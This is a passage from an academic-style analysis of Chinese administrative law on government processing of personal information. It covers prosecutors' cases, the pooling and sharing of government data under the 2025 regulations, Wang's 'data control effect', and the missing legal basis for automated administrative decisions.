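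The cases that prosecutors publicise suggest that they mainly target agencies for doing too little to protect personal information. Han counts five administrative cases among the eleven model cases on personal information published by the Supreme People's Procuratorate, the national prosecuting body. All five concerned agencies that had failed to protect it, mainly through weak supervision. Wang's test instead addresses excessive processing by agencies themselves.

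A case from Laizhou, in Shandong province, shows how an inquiry can reach a regulator. Two people obtained more than 500 phone cards registered in other people's names, used them to open online accounts and sold them (Xiao Fang and colleagues, *Procuratorate Daily*, 2022). At a public hearing, the two accepted civil liability. The telecom company admitted that it had no warning or review procedure for bulk registrations, and prosecutors then raised the matter with the company and its regulator.

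Zhou Jingjing and Du Yejing (2022) report that a telecom clerk in Wuhan used customers' new numbers to collect sign-up rewards, leaking nearly a thousand numbers and earning about 6,400 yuan. The court convicted the clerk and granted everything the prosecutors asked for, including compensation and a public apology.

More recent cases have a wider scope, but most still target private offenders. MLex's *China's top prosecutor highlights landmark public-interest cases on data protection* (2026) describes six cases, on subjects such as smart parking and facial recognition in housing estates, as part of a push that extends to public services. To mark the PIPL's fifth anniversary in November 2026, the Supreme People's Procuratorate released eight more cases, which Xinhua (2026) published under the title *涉网络“开盒”、“饭圈”乱象等，最高检发布案例*. None of the eight targets an agency for its own processing of personal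 information.

One of them involved a gang in Jinhua, Zhejiang province, that sold household registration, property and location records for about 1.98 million yuan. The court sentenced eleven people to between eight months and three and a half years in prison. Prosecutors also alerted the institutions the records had come from, and the authorities dealt with the insiders who had leaked them. Leakers are easier to pursue than agencies, which can usually cite some public duty. But *SPC urges personal data infringement crackdown* (Cao, 2026) quotes a statement in which the Supreme People's Court partly blamed stolen and leaked data on poor management by "certain governments".

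## Pooled data and automated decisions, 2022 to 2026

Wang's three-step test applies to one act of processing at a time. Increasingly, however, many government agencies feed records into a shared platform, other agencies later use those records for their own purposes, and software may help make the decision. Wang discussed these systems in a second 2022 article, *数治与法治*, on the legal limits of digital administration, and in *政务数据汇集的风险及其法律控制* (2024), on the risks of pooling government data and how the law might control them.

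### How pooling strains the test

In September 2022 the State Council's General Office told every region and department to pool and share more data, in a guide to building a national government data system (*全国一体化政务大数据体系建设指南*). Wang cites the guide for the slogan 应归尽归, roughly "pool everything that ought to be pooled". Jamestown Foundation's *New Rules Advance Data-Based Governance System* traces the drive to the strategy of the Communist Party, which in 2019 listed data as a factor of production alongside labour, capital and land.

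Government data pools can be very large and can make public services much more convenient. Xing Can (2025) reports in the newspaper *China City News* that Chuzhou, a city in Anhui province, has gathered 26 billion records from 60 public bodies. People there make 94% fewer trips to government offices for 35 bundled services. Getting the papers to open a transport business now takes a day, down from a reported half a month.

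Pooling data makes it harder to tell which agency's legal authority applies. A tax bureau's power to read income records comes from tax law, but a city data bureau that stores the same records does not assess taxes. Wang warned in 2024 that bodies holding key data could become hubs that control other agencies. His test depends on what power an agency used when it processed someone's information, but a hub may never make a decision about anyone.

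Pooling data weakens the purpose requirement more. Zhang Qingbo (2025), in *数字赋能政府监管的法治风险及其因应*, an article on the legal risks of digital regulation, cites *数治与法治* to argue that a government breaches Article 6 of the PIPL if it collects data first and looks for uses later. Zhang also follows the 2024 article in requiring that sharing have a real and specific purpose that serves a particular administrative task. A general-purpose pool, by contrast, is designed to be useful for tasks that nobody has thought of yet.

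Proportionality is hard to judge because the harm builds up gradually. A housing office that checks one applicant's date of birth does almost no damage. But Zhang Qingbo, citing Wang's 2024 article, notes that the risk of theft, tampering and leaks grows with the amount of data stored. Large-scale monitoring can also intrude on private life and discourage public discussion. An official who assesses each query separately will find every one harmless, so someone also has to assess the pooled data as a whole.

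### Passing records between agencies

In Zhang Qingbo's example of how sharing goes wrong, food-safety inspectors collect personal information to keep food safe, then pass it to urban-management officers, who police matters such as street trading, to use in their own enforcement. The two purposes are not directly related, and Zhang Qingbo considers this enough to cast doubt on the original collection.

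Suppose a dumpling seller gave the inspectors a home address so that they could trace an outbreak of food poisoning. Even though the inspectors held the address lawfully, under Wang's test the urban-management office would need its own power to obtain it and a reason why it could not speak to the seller at the stall instead.

Zhang Qingbo would normally let agencies share personal information only when they are carrying out the same statute or pursuing the same regulatory aim. Zhang cites Huang Zhijie's 2025 article on purpose limits in sharing between agencies, *目的限定视角下行政机关间共享个人信息行为的法治约束*, for the point that information should stay within uses that the person could reasonably foresee. This resembles Liu Quan's expectations test, which agencies could stretch by making sharing habitual. The same-statute condition is harder to stretch because agencies cannot change a statute by sharing more,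 but an official could meet the same-aim condition by describing both food inspection and street patrols as keeping public order.

When the purposes differ, Zhang Qingbo would let agencies share data only if a law or administrative regulation authorises it or an important public interest makes it necessary. The requesting agency would have to give reasons and use the least intrusive method. Huang suggests one such method, in which the agency holding the data answers standard queries through a dedicated interface without handing over the raw data. The urban-management officers could then learn whether a stall has a valid licence without seeing where its owner lives.

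The public-interest alternative is looser than Wang's test because an important interest can explain why the government wants the information without showing that the legislature gave anyone the power to take it. Zhang Qingbo models the alternative on the emergency basis in Article 13, but the legislature wrote that basis into the PIPL itself.

### The 2025 data-sharing regulations

The State Council (2025) issued the Regulations on Sharing of Government Data as Decree No. 809, and they took effect on 1 August 2025. They are administrative regulations and so have the rank that Article 34 of the PIPL requires, unlike the State Council's 2016 measures, which DigiChina classed as policy. An agency can now cite regulations of that rank when it asks for another agency's files.

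Most of the duties promote sharing. A department may not collect the same data again if shared data is enough for it to do its job, according to Xinhua's *China unveils new regulations on government data sharing* (2025). A longer Chinese summary by the same agency, 新华社 (2025), adds that departments may not set conditions that obstruct sharing. They must connect existing platforms to one national system and, in principle, may not build new exchange systems. The Regulations also set procedures and deadlines for requests, provide for correcting errors and resolving disputes, and make the receiving department responsible for the security of the data it uses.

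The ban on repeat collection spares people some needless form-filling, but it also removes one way for them to learn what the government wants to know. When a pension office asks a widow for a death certificate, she knows that it is looking into her case. If the office gets the record from a platform instead, she has to rely on the notice required by Article 35 of the PIPL, which is subject to exceptions.

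The important wording on purpose and necessity is in Article 3 of the Regulations, which defines sharing as using another department's data, or supplying data to another department, because of a need to perform duties according to law (quoted in *深度解读《政务数据共享条例》*, a commentary by the Shenzhen security company 零信技术, 2025). This definition implies a lawful duty and a real need, but it gives no way of measuring the need.

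Sector rules that predate the Regulations suggest how officials might handle it. Under the Ministry of Transport's *交通运输政务数据共享管理办法*, a department that wants data must state its need and the intended use, and the supplying department must respond promptly and free of charge. All data is shareable unless a law or policy expressly forbids it. An auditor can later compare the stated use with the actual one. But the default puts the burden of justification on the department that refuses, whereas Wang puts it on the agency that wants the information.

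According to MLex's *China enacts regulations to boost government data sharing, effective Aug. 1* (2025), the Regulations require departments to evaluate the impact on personal information when they prepare their data catalogues, before the department head approves them. Departments may not yet know which office will ask for the records or why, so the evaluation cannot establish that a later use is necessary. Article 55 of the PIPL partly fills this gap by also requiring a self-assessment before one processor gives personal information to another.

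It therefore matters whether the Regulations authorise sharing for a new purpose or only organise sharing that is already lawful. Zhang Qingbo takes the second view because the Regulations set no conditions for sharing personal information. By contrast, Zhang Qingbo accepts Article 33 of the Administrative Licensing Law as authority for agencies to share licensing information. That article is a better source of authority than a decree about government data in general because it covers one kind of record. Zhang Qingbo's reading of the Regulations is also the only one that gives the purpose requirement in Article 6 much effect. If the Regulations authorised every transfer that a department says it needs, the food inspectors could send their files to any department that said it needed them.

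### The data control effect

By 2025 Wang was concerned with the agencies themselves as well as the information they processed. Administrative law has traditionally treated an office's equipment as an internal matter, because a new filing cabinet does not change who may issue a licence. Paper files also recorded who had drafted, approved and signed a decision. Wang argues that this arrangement no longer works when agencies use shared databases and algorithms, because whoever sets the access permissions, data formats and decision rules can shape what other officials decide.

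He calls this the "data control effect", in which data architecture and algorithmic rules redistribute power within the administration without legal authorization. He chose the word "effect" because the power exists in fact but not in law, and he compares it to a valve that controls where water flows and how fast. A data centre with no formal say in a case can still delay opening an interface or withhold access to a data field, and the agency that depends on it must wait. An office that pays for the computing can also dictate terms to one that cannot afford its own.

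Wang follows this power in three directions.

Private contractors often build and run government systems, so an agency may formally make a decision while a contractor's engineers determine how the system reaches it. Wang cites a public data platform that drops some services after a policy change. Users may see only a message about a technical fault, so they cannot tell that someone has changed the access rules, or whom to complain to. When a faulty system harms somebody, the data supplier, the developer and the agency that signed the decision can each blame another.

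**Shifts of power between levels of government.** A higher department can write its policies into the code of an approval platform, which narrows the choices open to local officials. Wang also cites research on police automation, where junior staff have to refer errors to the higher-level body that runs the system. Technology that was supposed to flatten the bureaucracy can add a layer to it. Power sometimes moves down as well, and local bodies may end up doing enforcement work that they have no legal standing to do.

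On China's "Internet + regulation" platforms, several regulators see a company's violations in real time and act on the same information. One department's data can let another act outside its original remit. Wang fears that data will come to determine powers that the law should determine. He expresses this by changing one character in 权责法定 (powers and duties set by law) to make 权责数定 (powers and duties set by data). In *跨部门协同的法治界限*, on the legal limits of cooperation between departments, Zheng Xiaojun (2025) likewise warns that sharing resources, services or technology can give departments statutory powers that the law never assigned to them. Zheng would have a department handle alone whatever its own expertise covers, and bring in others only for problems that need theirs.

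Wang applies a criterion from Danish administrative law to contractors. An agency has bought a technical service and transferred no power if the programmers cannot in practice decide any legal question while they build and run the system. The agency needs clear statutory authority to hand over the work if it can neither understand nor closely control how the system makes decisions about citizens.

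A company that programs a welfare system is doing arithmetic if the agency tells it to reject applicants with incomes above a fixed figure, but it is interpreting the law if it has to choose whether money from a grandson counts as income. The criterion is hard to meet with machine-learning systems, because an agency may control the contract and the training data and still be unable to explain a particular result.

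### Identify, test, authorise

Wang's remedy begins with identifying who holds real control. He would look for whoever can decisively influence key steps, such as allocating resources, starting enforcement or forming a regulatory judgement. An organisation chart or the signature on the final decision will not show this. A dispatch platform that does not itself approve or reject applications still has real control if its settings determine which applicants reach the next stage.

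The next step is to judge whether the new distribution of power is acceptable in substance, given constitutional and legal principles and the work involved. Wang accepts centralisation where officials need fast, data-heavy responses. Citing a study of China's coal industry, he argues that vertically integrated technology can improve regulation and prevent hazards. He also accepts national or provincial platforms for standard, repetitive services, and national rules for data formats, interfaces and security.

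He wants far more local discretion where decisions affect basic rights or depend on value judgements and knowledge of the individual case. His model for dividing the work is German tax software, for which the federal government leads on common standards while the states keep day-to-day administration.

Arrangements that fail this examination have to change. Those that pass need legal authority, and its form depends on what is at stake:

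| What the body does | Authority it needs |
|---|---|
| Affects citizens' basic rights, or leaves other agencies with almost no discretion (for example, a central data hub) | Specific rules made by the legislature |
| Provides technical support such as data cleaning | Lesser administrative documents may set out its tasks |

The lower row is hard to reconcile with Article 34, which does not let a state organ base its powers over personal information on a lower-ranking document. The two are compatible if the document only assigns work within an agency that already has statutory authority. Even then, "cleaning" can harm people, since a technician who merges the files of two people with the same name may cause one of them to lose a pension.

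To support the scheme, Wang proposes named user accounts, automatic logs, annual reports on digital powers and lawsuits by prosecutors. He also wants governments to compare their lists of statutory powers with their data-sharing lists and platform permissions, so that nobody can open a file without a matching legal duty. This comparison is the most practical part of the proposal, because an auditor could do it line by line. Hu Shuigen, Wang Xianbo and Feng Minqi (2026) report in *我国政府数据权力清单制度的建设与优化研究* that central and local governments have already experimented with lists of data powers.

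Identifying the hidden centres of power is harder. Wang wants the legislature to review new platforms before they start, but the people who understand a platform best usually run it and have little reason to describe themselves as its real decision-makers.

### Decisions by software

In his 2026 survey, Wang reports that no national legislation in China defines an automated administrative decision and that no constitutional or statutory provision gives agencies a general, explicit basis for making one. Chinese lawyers generally believe agencies may automate part of their decision-making, and agencies already do so.

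The closest rule is Article 24 of the PIPL, which requires automated decisions to be transparent and fair. When such a decision greatly affects a person's rights and interests, the person may ask for an explanation and may refuse a decision made solely by automated means. None of the PIPL's special provisions on state organs deals with automated decisions, so Wang concludes that Article 24 applies to agencies through Article 33.

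The deduction is sound, but it gives people less protection than a legal basis would. Article 24 regulates how a processor automates decisions but does not specify which decisions an agency may automate. Zhang Qingbo would bar software entirely from ordering administrative detention or applying rules that call for discretion or judgement. In other cases above a threshold, people could refuse automation, for instance when a decision would close their business or bar them from their occupation. Zhang would also extend the right to an explanation to every unfavourable decision, because the laws on penalties and licensing already require agencies to give reasons.

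Qi Yanping (2025) is more optimistic in *行政法治的数智化法理*, on the legal theory of digital administration. Qi sees the move from face-to-face dealings to screens as part of a long development towards less subjective law enforcement. A program that applies a fixed scale avoids the risk that an official will favour a cousin or dislike someone's accent. Qi's conditions are that the systems must be secure and trustworthy, the scales for discretion must have a scientific basis, and society must broadly agree to let algorithms apply the rules. Qi also requires that people remain the subjects of the law and that liability still rest on free will.

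Zhang Qingbo responds to this kind of optimism by arguing that automation moves discretion from officials to the engineers who choose the variables and their weights. Both accounts can be right about different tasks, since an engineer has little to decide when automating a speed limit but a great deal when automating a test of "genuine hardship". Wang's concern applies even to the simple cases. The Henan health codes also had fixed colours and an impersonal screen, and officials still used them against particular people.

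Parts of the 2026 survey need updating. Wang writes that China has no centralised infrastructure for government data and cites the 2016 measures as the rules on sharing, but he does not mention the 2025 Regulations, which require a single national system. He may still be right about practice, because departments have resisted sharing for decades and the Regulations do not by themselves connect their databases. The Regulations deal with sharing, so they do not provide the missing legal basis for automated decisions.

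Wang also states that no citizen has sued the Chinese government over automated administrative decision-making. Whether this is accurate depends largely on the missing definition of that term. In his 2025 article, Wang describes roadside cameras that identify, document and review traffic offences with no human involvement. If the resulting fines count as automated decisions, it would be surprising if no driver had ever contested one in court. His statement is more plausible if it refers only to lawsuits that challenge the automation itself, because a plaintiff would first have to discover that software had made the decision.
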